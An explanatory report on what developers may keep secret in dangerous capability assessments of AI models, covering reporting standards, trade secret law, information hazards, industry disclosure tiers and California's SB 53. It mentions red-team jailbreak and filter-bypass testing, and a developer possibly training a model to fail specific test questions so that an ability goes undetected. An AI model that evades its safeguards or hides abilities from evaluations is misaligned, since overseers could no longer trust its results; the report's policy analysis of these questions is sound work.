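# Which parts of a dangerous capability assessment are legitimately secret

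## What does a dangerous capability assessment contain, and who must publish it?

A dangerous capability assessment consists of tests of whether an artificial intelligence model could contribute to severe harm, and a judgment based on the results. Such harms include a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or the model escaping its operators' control. Leading AI companies test new models for these abilities and publish an account of what they found in a model report, which some call a system card and others a model card.

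Companies began publishing these reports voluntarily. California and the European Union now have rules about them, and both let developers leave some information out. People disagree about which parts developers may properly omit, because details that let a biologist check a company's claim may also help a competitor or someone who wants to cause harm.

### The parts of an assessment

Model reports have no common format. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for tests of chemical and biological abilities. It consists of 28 reporting criteria, which its authors revised after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Most of the authors work for testing organizations or research institutes, so the standard reflects what people who want more disclosure would like to see. It covers only the reporting, so a developer could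 meet every criterion while describing a bad test. The paper includes sample passages about an imaginary model, Apex 2.7, which make good illustrations because nothing in them is real or dangerous.

An assessment starts from a threat scenario, a short account of who might do what harm and what help from an AI model would make the difference. In one sample passage, a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen. The scenario assumes that laboratory skill is a major obstacle for many such groups, so the assessment should test whether the model gives PhD-level advice on laboratory technique in a form a novice could use. If the scenario instead assumed that the real obstacle was buying the materials, the test would have to change, because a quiz on technique would measure little of interest.

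The next part of the assessment is the test tasks. The simplest format is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with a scoring rule. The imaginary developer's benchmark has 48 questions, each with about six steps of a laboratory procedure to check for errors. A harmless example might describe a yeast culture that a school class failed to grow and ask which step went wrong. In other, much longer tasks, the model uses tools and works toward a goal over many steps.

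The format affects how hard a test is. Multiple-choice options can contain hints, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that scores on such questions may correlate poorly with scores on open-ended ones. But open-ended answers need to be graded by human experts or a second AI model. Human graders disagree with one another, and AI graders tend to recognize answers from their own model family and grade them generously. A result such as "scored 70% on a biology test" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the question format and, for open-ended questions, who or what graded the answers.

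Elicitation is everything the testers do to bring out a model's full ability. They may try many prompts, allow repeated attempts, or fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples). They may also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. In the sample text, the testers collect five answers to each question, keep the best one, and allow the model up to 120 seconds per answer, compared with 30 for ordinary customers.

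Weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. McCaslin and colleagues cite 2023 work by Davidson and co-authors, which found that a single elicitation technique can raise a model's benchmark results to the level of significantly larger models. The sample scores for Apex 2.7 show the same effect on a smaller scale. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, which indicates how much of the average might be due to chance.

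| How the testers ran the model | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setup | 47.3% (42.1–52.5) | 68.8% |
| Extra scaffolding | 52.6% (47.9–57.3) | 71.2% |
| Extra scaffolding, more time and text, best of five answers | 63.7% (58.9–68.5) | 81.9% |

The best score deserves its own column. Customers of most products care about the average, but here one dangerous answer might be enough to cause harm, even if the model usually fails. An occasional success also suggests what a better scaffold could produce reliably.

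These numbers mean little without a comparison with humans. In the sample text, 15 scientists with doctorates average 62%. The imaginary model falls short of them in the standard setup and roughly matches them in the last one. If a developer published only the top row and didn't mention elicitation, readers would conclude that the model falls short of experts and would have no way to correct that impression. Readers also need to know who the humans were. McCaslin and colleagues criticize model reports that rate a model "above human average" without specifying what sort of human.

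Developers then test their safeguards, the measures that keep people from misusing a deployed model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who holds an account. Testing the model with its safeguards off shows what an attacker could get after defeating them, and trying to defeat them gives some idea of how hard that would be. The imaginary developer's team spends 240 hours of work trying, using 47 jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse) and 39 ways around the content filters.

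McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them. They suggest that removing a model's refusals can damage its abilities. If so, a score from a model without safeguards may also underestimate what the model can do.

The last part is the risk judgment, which developers usually tie to a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop. In a sample passage, a developer uses a multiple-choice test to inform this judgment. It registers beforehand with an outside body that a score under 60%, which is what undergraduates score, will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score counts only as weak evidence of danger and leads to more testing, because answering multiple-choice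 questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory.

Fixing the number early matters because a company that chooses it afterwards can pick one its model happens to pass. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state what evidence would overturn their conclusion, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone involved disagreed. They find that real model reports often omit even basic facts about method.

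### Who reads it, and why anyone would hide part of it

The public readers of a model report are, in practice, journalists, academics and advocacy groups. They read it mainly to decide whether to believe the company, so they need the conclusion and enough evidence to see whether it follows. They also use the results to look ahead. If scores on a biology test are climbing quickly, hospitals, laboratories and governments have some warning. That warning matters most for models that anyone can download, because a developer can't withdraw those once they are released.

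Other developers read an assessment for its methods, because this kind of testing is new and companies can learn from one another's mistakes if they can see them. Outside evaluators want even more detail, because they may try to reproduce a result, and because a low score could come from a weak model or from too little effort to elicit its capabilities. Sometimes a developer shows an evaluator material that it keeps from everyone else. The evaluator can then publish an attestation, a statement confirming that it has seen the material and giving its conclusions.

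Regulators read disclosures to check companies' claims and to decide what rules to write next. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law this way. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, public bodies trust them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, but verify what they are told. On this view, disclosure is partly a way to collect evidence for later policy, which makes the quality of what companies disclose somewhat more important.

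However, rivals also read published documents, and people who want to misuse the model may too. Four terms come up often in arguments about what to withhold from these readers.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company's private set of prompts and tools for getting better work out of its model might qualify.

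An information hazard is the risk that true information will reach people who could do harm with it. McCaslin and colleagues give the examples of detailed instructions for acquiring a chemical or biological weapon and little-known facts about specific pathogens. An attention hazard is the risk created by pointing people to a harmful possibility, even without technical detail. Suppose a developer wrote in a model report that the model had done surprisingly well at planning one neglected type of attack. Nobody could carry out the attack from that sentence, but somebody might start looking into it.

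Redaction removes specific content from a document that is otherwise public, and it can be quite precise. McCaslin and colleagues print a sample biology question with the name of the pathogen blacked out, along with some 600 words of laboratory procedure in the answer. Readers can still see that the question called for a detailed, step-by-step protocol, but not how to carry it out. A note adds that the question's difficulty was about average for the test.

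### What developers must publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must publish a framework, a standing document on how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. (Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.)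 An ordinary model report is enough if it includes this content. The act doesn't specify how detailed the summaries must be, and it encourages, but doesn't require, disclosures that match industry best practice. Developers may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

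The EU's rules distinguish much more sharply between what the regulator sees and what the public sees. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a Code of Practice that companies may sign as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters expected that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations it covers. A company that signs commits to sending a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, by the time it puts a model on the market, though the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it gets an interim version. This report is far fuller than the model reports companies publish. It includes all test results relevant to the risks, an account of the tasks, scoring and elicitation, any comparison with humans, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company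 may redact it only where national security law requires. The company also publishes a summary, but only so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the company may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

Under the EU Code, material that a company keeps from the public will normally still reach the AI Office. SB 53 has no matching duty to file the full assessment of a newly released model with the state. It instead requires companies to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The unredacted version of a public report stays in the developer's files, so a redaction in California depends much more on the company's word.

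New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers can already register, according to EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

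### The four kinds of content in dispute

Most of the argument about what to withhold concerns four kinds of content. The first is task content, meaning the test questions and their answers. Some of it would be dangerous to publish, and even a harmless question loses its value as a test if future models train on it. But without examples, an outsider can't tell whether the test was relevant to the threat.

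Elicitation methods are awkward for another reason. The prompts and scaffolds that make a test thorough may also improve a product, and attackers can use the tricks that get past a model's refusals. But skeptical readers need these methods more than any other part of an assessment, because they can change a score so much.

Scores contain no instructions. Developers worry about publishing them for commercial reasons, because results on a long list of tasks may show a competitor where a model is strong and where the company is heading. Safeguard details cover how the filters and account checks work, how well they held up in testing, and what they miss, which an attacker would especially want to know. But a claim that a capable model is safe to release often depends on the safeguards, and nobody outside the company can check that claim without some of these details.

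## On what grounds may part of an assessment be withheld?

Publishing any of these four kinds of content disadvantages the developer in some way, so a disadvantage alone can't justify withholding it. The three strong reasons for secrecy are that publication can destroy a trade secret, give an attacker useful information, or spoil a test that people want to reuse.

Each reason for secrecy concerns a different audience, which limits what it can justify. A company needs to protect trade secrets from competitors, but that gives it little reason to refuse a regulator who promises confidentiality. Dangerous biological detail has to stay away from attackers, but a company might safely show it to a competitor's biosecurity team. Test questions only have to stay out of future models' training data.

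### Trade secrets

California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act protects information if it has independent economic value, actual or potential, because the public and possible competitors don't generally know it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act adds that other people must not be able to work the information out easily by proper means, such as buying a product and testing it. California's legislature left that requirement out of its definition. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive makes secrecy and value separate conditions. People who normally deal with this kind of information must not generally know it or have easy access to it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

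All three laws can protect a new combination of familiar parts. That helps developers who want to protect their elicitation methods, because a testing team may combine well-known prompts, tools and retry rules into a method that works unusually well.

Elicitation methods have the strongest claim to trade secret protection of anything in an assessment, because a competitor who had the code of a good scaffold could copy it within days. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that such details qualify more easily than summaries do, because competitors can copy specific instructions directly, whereas a general description tends to reveal little about how a company works. On that reasoning, a developer could protect the code of its scaffold, but would struggle to protect the fact that it used one or the number of attempts it allowed.

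Private test questions are less certain to qualify as trade secrets. They have a kind of economic value, because a competitor could copy them and save the cost of writing its own. But a company that never sells or licenses its tests would have to explain how better safety testing at other companies takes business away from it.

Once a model is on sale, anyone can run a public benchmark on it, so the score is probably not a trade secret under the federal and EU definitions. The case for protecting scores from a version without safeguards is somewhat stronger, because outsiders can't test that version. Details of safeguards could also qualify, since a filter that stops misuse without annoying ordinary customers has commercial value, though security is the more obvious reason to withhold them. A capability threshold, or the reasoning behind a decision to release a model, seems unlikely to meet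 the test of economic value.

A company may leave a trade secret out of a legally required report only if the disclosure law allows it, because trade secret statutes mainly let owners sue people who steal or leak their secrets. SB 53 allows such omissions. The EU directive leaves in force any rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities in the public interest. California's AB 2013, which covers training data, makes no exception for trade secrets, and one AI company has gone to court over it.

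### The xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. The law also covers models released since the start of 2022. xAI (now called SpaceXAI), which makes the Grok models, sued over the law on December 29, 2025.

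xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets, and in its methods of cleaning them, in its request to suspend the law, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It argued that a competitor who learned of a source would acquire it, while consumers would get little from the list and would rather know how well a model performs. xAI added that it already publishes performance information, such as tests for political bias. This fits poorly with any claim that scores are trade secrets, although none of xAI's examples concerned dangerous capabilities.

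The constitutional argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given a federal regulator health and safety studies of its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing them could be a taking if the company had submitted them while the statute promised confidentiality, but not if it had submitted them after Congress changed the rules, because by then Monsanto knew they could be disclosed.

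xAI made two versions of the argument. One was that AB 2013 appropriates its secrets outright. Hattingh knows of nobody who has ever won such a claim over trade secrets. The other was that the law interferes with the secrets so heavily that it amounts to a taking. For this, a court weighs the economic damage, the public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it invested. The law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI on expectations, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out. Hattingh answers that nobody has a long-standing right to keep summaries of AI training data secret, and that a company entering a new industry should expect rules to follow.

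If companies get used to broad trade secret exemptions in safety reporting, they may later have a stronger claim that they relied on them, so it is easier for lawmakers to set narrow exemptions early.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend AB 2013, California's AI training data law. He accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found xAI's case too abstract and criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Courts in that circuit expect a company to describe a secret precisely enough to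 separate it from general knowledge in the field.

This was a ruling on an early request, and xAI may do better with more evidence. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, caution that the challenges could still succeed in part. xAI appealed, and on November 18, 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision. The court had published no ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

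The appeal could affect safety disclosures even if the trade secret argument fails, because xAI also argues that AB 2013 compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but it needed to show that it was likely to. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, is devoted to that question and compares the required summary to an ingredient label. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI on free speech could threaten SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. The trade secret claim threatens these laws less. SB 53 and New York's act exempt trade secrets, and Hattingh thinks the public interest is also stronger where a law concerns mass casualties.

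Bernal's reasoning suggests that if a developer calls its elicitation methods a trade secret, whoever decides what to redact from the assessment can reasonably expect it to explain, at least in confidence, which part differs from published methods and why a competitor would want it. Saying only that the methods are valuable would be roughly what xAI said about its data.

OpenAI and Anthropic posted their training data summaries without suing, and Sokhansanj takes this as a sign that companies can comply without revealing anything valuable. That seems right, but OpenAI's summary was especially general, and it may have been safe to publish because it told readers very little.

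### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for dangerous information comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which sorts these hazards partly by how the information causes harm. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that someone could develop without being given the details. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is public, because pointing an attacker to a good option among a huge number saves a lot of searching.

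The correct answer to an assessment question about growing a virus may be a data hazard, and a detailed threat scenario may give somebody an idea for an attack.

Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an opponent who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A single redaction in an otherwise complete report carries this risk, as does a company's sudden silence on a subject it used to report on.

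Bostrom's typology covers every way true information can harm somebody, but many of those harms don't justify secrecy in a safety report. It includes the harm to a firm when competitors learn its intellectual property, and even the harm to a person or organization when embarrassing facts come out. A developer therefore can't justify a redaction just by showing that the typology includes the harm.

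Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe offered a way to do the weighing in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked when publishing AI research would help people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. Their first consideration is what attackers would learn without the publication, from their own discoveries or other sources. If they would soon have the information anyway, withholding it gains little. The next is whether attackers and defenders have the skill and resources to use the information. Defenders must also be able to find a fix that works, and it must reach the people who need it.

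Suppose a model being tested correctly explains why a laboratory culture of a dangerous virus keeps dying. If the explanation is in a standard textbook, publishing the model's answer adds almost nothing. If knowing it takes years of bench experience, the answer could be a real help to an attacker who already has a laboratory, though perhaps not to one with no laboratory experience. Defenders would gain little from the exact wording, because they can't protect people from a virus with a software update.

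A developer also has a reason to withhold an answer if the released model's safeguards block the question, because printing the answer would give an attacker what the safeguards were supposed to withhold. But if the model answers the question for any customer, an attacker doesn't need the report, and the developer can't consistently argue that the answer is too dangerous to print.

Now suppose the developer publishes only that the model matched experts on a 48-question test of laboratory troubleshooting. An attacker may find this mildly encouraging, but still has to get the model to answer harmful requests. A health agency learns that expert advice may be getting easier to find, and can decide whether to tighten controls on materials or equipment. Here the benefit of publishing outweighs the risk, even though both disclosures come from the same test.

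Writing about research, Shevlane and Dafoe cautioned AI researchers against simply copying the habits of computer security. Security researchers often publish a software flaw once the vendor has had time to fix it, because a patch can reach most users quickly. But many harmful uses of AI exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, which take much longer to fix. Biology is an extreme case, as the virus example shows, while a trick for getting past a content filter is closer to an ordinary software flaw.

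The main difficulty in practice is estimating what attackers already have. They differ greatly in skill, and several harmless details may combine into something useful, so there is a case for caution when nobody can make a good estimate. But a company can't easily prove in public that a detail is dangerous without revealing it, so outsiders can't easily catch a false claim. Vaguer claims of danger should therefore count for less. A cleared biologist could check the claim that a passage names a step that novices usually get wrong and that is missing from the open literature, but the claim that a passage "relates to biological weapons" is too vague to justify withholding it, because the same is true of the whole assessment.

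### Test integrity

Developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a later model may reproduce the answers from memory. Its score then measures memory as well as ability, so it isn't fairly comparable with the scores of earlier models. Evaluators call this contamination.

If test questions leak into a model's training data, they can inflate its score. For most products that makes the seller look good, but in a dangerous capability assessment it makes the model look more dangerous. This gives the developer an excuse to dismiss a high score, so the score is not much use as a warning, even though overstating danger seems safer than understating it. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model to refuse or fail those particular ones, and the test would then miss an ability that the model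 still had.

These are good reasons to hold back questions, answers and scoring keys. They don't justify withholding the number of questions, the answer format, the graders or the scores, because none of that helps a future model pass. Publishing one or two examples spoils only those examples. These reasons no longer apply once a developer has stopped using a test, so the developer can then publish the questions unless they are dangerous in themselves.

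Secrecy about training data makes it harder for outsiders to detect contamination. Hattingh lists this among the reasons the public might want the summaries AB 2013 requires. If a company publishes neither its questions nor a useful account of its training data, readers have to take its word that the two don't overlap.

SB 53's list of permitted redactions doesn't mention test integrity. This probably makes little difference for now, because the act requires only summaries of assessments, which need not contain any test questions. If lawmakers ever required the questions too, a developer that wanted to withhold them would have to argue that disclosure would endanger public safety by ruining the test, or that the questions are a trade secret. The public safety argument would be fairly good for a test that several governments and companies depend on, but weak for one that a single company wrote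 recently and could easily replace.

### Reasons that don't count

Publishing a candid assessment can embarrass a company, give evidence to people who sue it, or persuade legislators to regulate it. These harms are real, but they result from readers learning something true about a risk that may affect them. Letting companies withhold information to avoid these harms would defeat the purpose of making them publish it.

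Other industries show how badly this can go. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about the heart risks of its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, as well as Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the tobacco industry's funding of flawed research. They don't accuse AI companies of anything on this scale, but they criticize publishing results only for models with safeguards already on. In ordinary capability testing, AI companies have picked among several versions of a model to do well on a benchmark, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. McCaslin and colleagues worry that similar practices could spread to safety testing.

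The threat of lawsuits may make companies less candid. If any weakness they admit can be used against them in court, lawyers may tell staff to run fewer tests or write less down. This problem is serious and might justify some legal protection for companies that report honestly. It doesn't justify redaction, because redaction also keeps the information from readers.

A single redaction can serve both a good reason and a bad one. For example, a section on elicitation might describe an original and valuable scaffold, and also reveal that the testers had two afternoons to try it before the launch. Redacting the whole section would protect the scaffold, but it would also hide how rushed the testing was. The company may sincerely want to protect the scaffold and still be glad that nobody will read about the rush.

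An outsider can learn more by asking whether the company could have removed less than by asking about motives, since even the staff who made the redaction may not be sure of theirs. In this case the company could have published the hours and the number of attempts, and withheld the code. An outsider can also ask whether the company would have removed the same passage if the results had been flattering. A company that publishes a type of score when it is low, but withholds it as too sensitive when it is high, should explain the difference, though information hazards may explain it.

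### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The most developed industry proposal on what to withhold comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the contents of a biological assessment among three audiences. It draws on expert discussions the Forum held and reflects preliminary thinking across its member companies, so it shows what developers themselves consider reasonable.

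Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for "trusted networks", which can include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers, important vendors and third parties that help them exchange information. Tier 3 is for the few parties who need the information to deal with the risk, such as the model's developer and, where appropriate, a government agency. For eight of the Forum's 18 kinds of information, the tier may depend on the results.

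| Tier | Tier doesn't normally depend on the results | Tier may depend on the results |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question; scientific domain; outline of the methods; methods used with public benchmarks; profile of human participants; results on public benchmarks; limitations of the study | Which models the study tested; example tasks; how the testers analyzed the data; main findings in outline |
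| 2. Trusted networks | Methods in depth | Fully specified threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation; model enhancements, such as scaffolds and fine-tuning |
| 3. Private | Training data; private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities of a model |

A developer that disclosed everything in the public tier would report its model's accuracy on both private and public tests, its estimate of the risk before and after adding safeguards, and how humans did on the same tasks. It would also acknowledge weaknesses, such as a small sample or results that may not generalize.

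The rule behind the tiers is precautionary. The Frontier Model Forum wants information to reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this won't create an information or attention hazard, so anyone who wants to publish has to show that publishing is safe. SB 53 puts the burden on whoever wants to withhold, since it permits only redactions necessary to protect one of the listed interests. If nobody knows whether a detail is dangerous, the Forum's rule withholds it, but SB 53, read strictly, does not allow it to be redacted.

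Shevlane and Dafoe's approach would also count how publication helps defenders. The Forum recognizes benefits such as public trust and allowing other researchers to repeat a study, but under its rule they can't outweigh a modest doubt about safety. That rule may be sensible for a detailed account of how to make a pathogen more transmissible, but it is harder to defend for a general account of how the testers interpreted their results, much of which the Forum also places in Tier 2.

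The tiers also mix hazards with commercial interests. The Forum gives both misuse and proprietary concerns as reasons to keep training data private, and Tier 2 covers both sensitive datasets and a company's own custom benchmarks. Yet the Tier 2 audience can include other AI developers, from whom a company would want to keep its trade secrets. A reader who knows only that something belongs in Tier 2 can't tell whether it is dangerous or only commercially sensitive.

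The same type of information can be harmless in one report and harmful in another, depending on the results. Naming the tested model is usually good practice, but if the test showed that the model was especially good at producing harmful information and had inadequate safeguards, naming it would tell attackers which model to use. The Forum makes an exception for models that are already public, reasoning that naming them lets outside security experts help with the problem. Some items in the middle column also depend on the results. A company may keep the exact branch of biology private, or describe the human participants only in general terms, if the results make those details sensitive.

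When a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum says that researchers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like the overall level of risk. When a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, the Forum reports the view of "some experts" that the developer should disclose more than usual. Details of a failed attempt are less useful to an attacker, and outsiders need them to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. The Forum doesn't formally adopt this view.

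Publishing a model's wrong answers but withholding its correct ones makes sense as a way to limit information hazards, because an attacker may learn much more from a correct answer than from a wrong one. This also partly explains why an honest company might publish a low score with all the details and say less about a high one.

But under such a rule, the public learns least about the models that worry testers most. As models improve, fewer developers will be able to claim that their models lack dangerous capabilities, so public reports would become thinner over time. The rule also has Bostrom's problem with secrecy, because once readers know about it, a thin report signals that the model did well on something dangerous. And a developer would have a respectable reason for silence just when it had the most to fear from embarrassment and lawsuits.

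A high score gives a good reason to withhold the model's correct answers, but no obvious reason to withhold the number of questions, the human comparison or how long staff had to study the results.

### STREAM's alternative

*STREAM*, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, addresses the same problem from the reader's side. Its authors come mainly from METR and SecureBio, which test AI models, and from the research institutes GovAI and Stanford HAI. They consulted people at AI companies, but *STREAM* does not represent any company's views in the way that the Forum's document represents its members' views.

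The reporting standard is meant to help developers write better reports and to let outsiders grade them, and it includes a three-page template. The paper compares it to the common checklist that medical researchers follow when they publish a clinical trial. According to the paper, the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks and to AI systems that improve themselves. For now it concentrates on benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on studies that measure how much a model helps human participants.

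Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- how the test relates to a threat (3 criteria)
- how the developer built and graded it (9)
- elicitation (3)
- the model's performance (3)
- the comparison with humans or some other baseline (5)
- how the developer interpreted the results (5)

Some of the criteria are alternatives, because a test graded by people needs a different description from one graded by a model. A test with one kind of grader therefore has to meet 22 or 23 of them. Several criteria have no counterpart in the Forum's public tier. For example, McCaslin and colleagues want a developer to predict how its models will perform in the near future and to report notable disagreements about what the results mean.

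Both proposals call for publishing an example question with any hazardous content removed, an account of how humans performed, and enough about the method for readers to judge the result. They disagree most clearly on elicitation. STREAM calls for a sufficiently detailed public description, while the Forum generally reserves the details for trusted networks. The Forum would also keep specific vulnerabilities private until the developer has fixed them or a set time has passed.

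McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit details that are too dangerous to publish, but say the report should then include an attestation from an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute. They flag the criteria where this is most likely to come up, but a developer may use the same procedure for any criterion if it reasonably believes that publication would be against the public interest. The Frontier Model Forum attaches no such condition to its tiers, so a company could follow them and still leave the public with no independent confirmation that the withheld material was dangerous, or that it supported the company's conclusion.

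## What did industry and its critics argue over California's SB 53?

A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have let an independent auditor see everything a developer redacted. Trade groups then argued that the bill would expose trade secrets and help attackers. By September, the bill no longer mentioned an auditor, and developers could publish summaries where earlier drafts had required results. Some of these changes addressed the trade groups' argument, but others had little to do with it.

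Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have let developers redact their safety records, but California's attorney general could have demanded the unredacted copies.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations. The bill required the largest developers to tell the public how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks, but it set no safety standards of its own.

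### How the bill changed between July and September

Two staff analyses from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection record the changes. The first, *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on July 16, contains the bill and the amendments that Wiener accepted there. The second, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on September 11, lists the ways legislators had since narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

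The July 8 text required each large developer to publish a safety and security protocol describing its practices "in specific detail". These included its testing procedures, its safeguards and how it judged whether they worked, and how it protected its unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The developer also had to describe how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. A company that used private questions and a private scaffold would have had to admit that nobody else could check its scores.

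When a developer released a model, it had to publish the results of its risk assessments, including any done by outside firms under contract. It also had to disclose how much access those firms had before release, when they had it, whether they were independent, and whether the developer had restricted what they could tell the public or the government. The developer also had to post on its website its assessments of the risks from using a model inside the company.

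The July amendments added a requirement that developers publish their capability thresholds, how they tested for them, and what they would do when a model crossed one. Committee staff noted that developers already used such thresholds in their own model reports. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Staff reasoned that if developers published their thresholds, outside experts could test models against them.

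Each report on a new model had to state whether the model had crossed a threshold and why the evidence supported the developer's conclusions. The developer also had to give its reasons for releasing the model, which the earlier text had required only if the release would pose a catastrophic risk. The first time a model crossed a threshold, the developer had to notify the attorney general within 15 days.

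The amendments also added yearly audits, starting in 2030 so that a market for AI auditors could develop. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too vague to determine that. The auditor wouldn't have had to judge whether the tests were any good or whether each redaction was justified. But the developer would have had to provide all the material it produced to comply with the act, so somebody outside the company would have read the parts withheld from the public.

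| Subject | July 8 text | With the July amendments | September 5 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing document | Protocol "in specific detail" | Also thresholds and planned responses | Description of the developer's approach, including thresholds |
| Whether outsiders can reproduce assessments | Required | Required | Not required |
| Report on a new model | Results | Results, reasons for the conclusions, thresholds crossed | Summaries of assessments and results |
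| Outside evaluators | Results, access, independence, restrictions | Same | Extent of their involvement |
| Reasons for release | Only if release would pose a catastrophic risk | For every model | Not required in the report |
| Assessments of internal use | Public | Public | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Independent audit | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same |

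Suppose a model scores just below its developer's threshold on a biology test, and an outside firm has three days to examine it. Under the July amendments, readers would have learned the threshold, the result, why the developer found it reassuring, and that the firm had only three days. Under the September text, the developer could probably comply by writing that it had tested for biological risk, that the model stayed below the threshold, and that an outside firm took part.

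### The trade groups' case

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made the best-known form of the security argument in its August 21 letter, *Senate Bill 53* (2025). It objected that the protocol had to include detailed information about risk assessments and safeguards, so publishing it risked "creating a roadmap for bad actors to exploit".

The Alliance also opposed the audits. It wrote that few standards existed for auditing an AI system and that companies had no established way to choose a reputable auditor. It also argued that auditors would often need to see trade secrets, and sometimes customers' personal information, and that giving them access to the AI system could create a security risk. The Alliance preferred that companies assess themselves, using voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

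The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a coalition, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In July the coalition compared publishing details of how a company protects its model weights to a bank posting the location of its cameras, the routines of its guards and how often it empties the vault. A company should keep such details secret, but they concern its own security rather than the tests of what a model can do.

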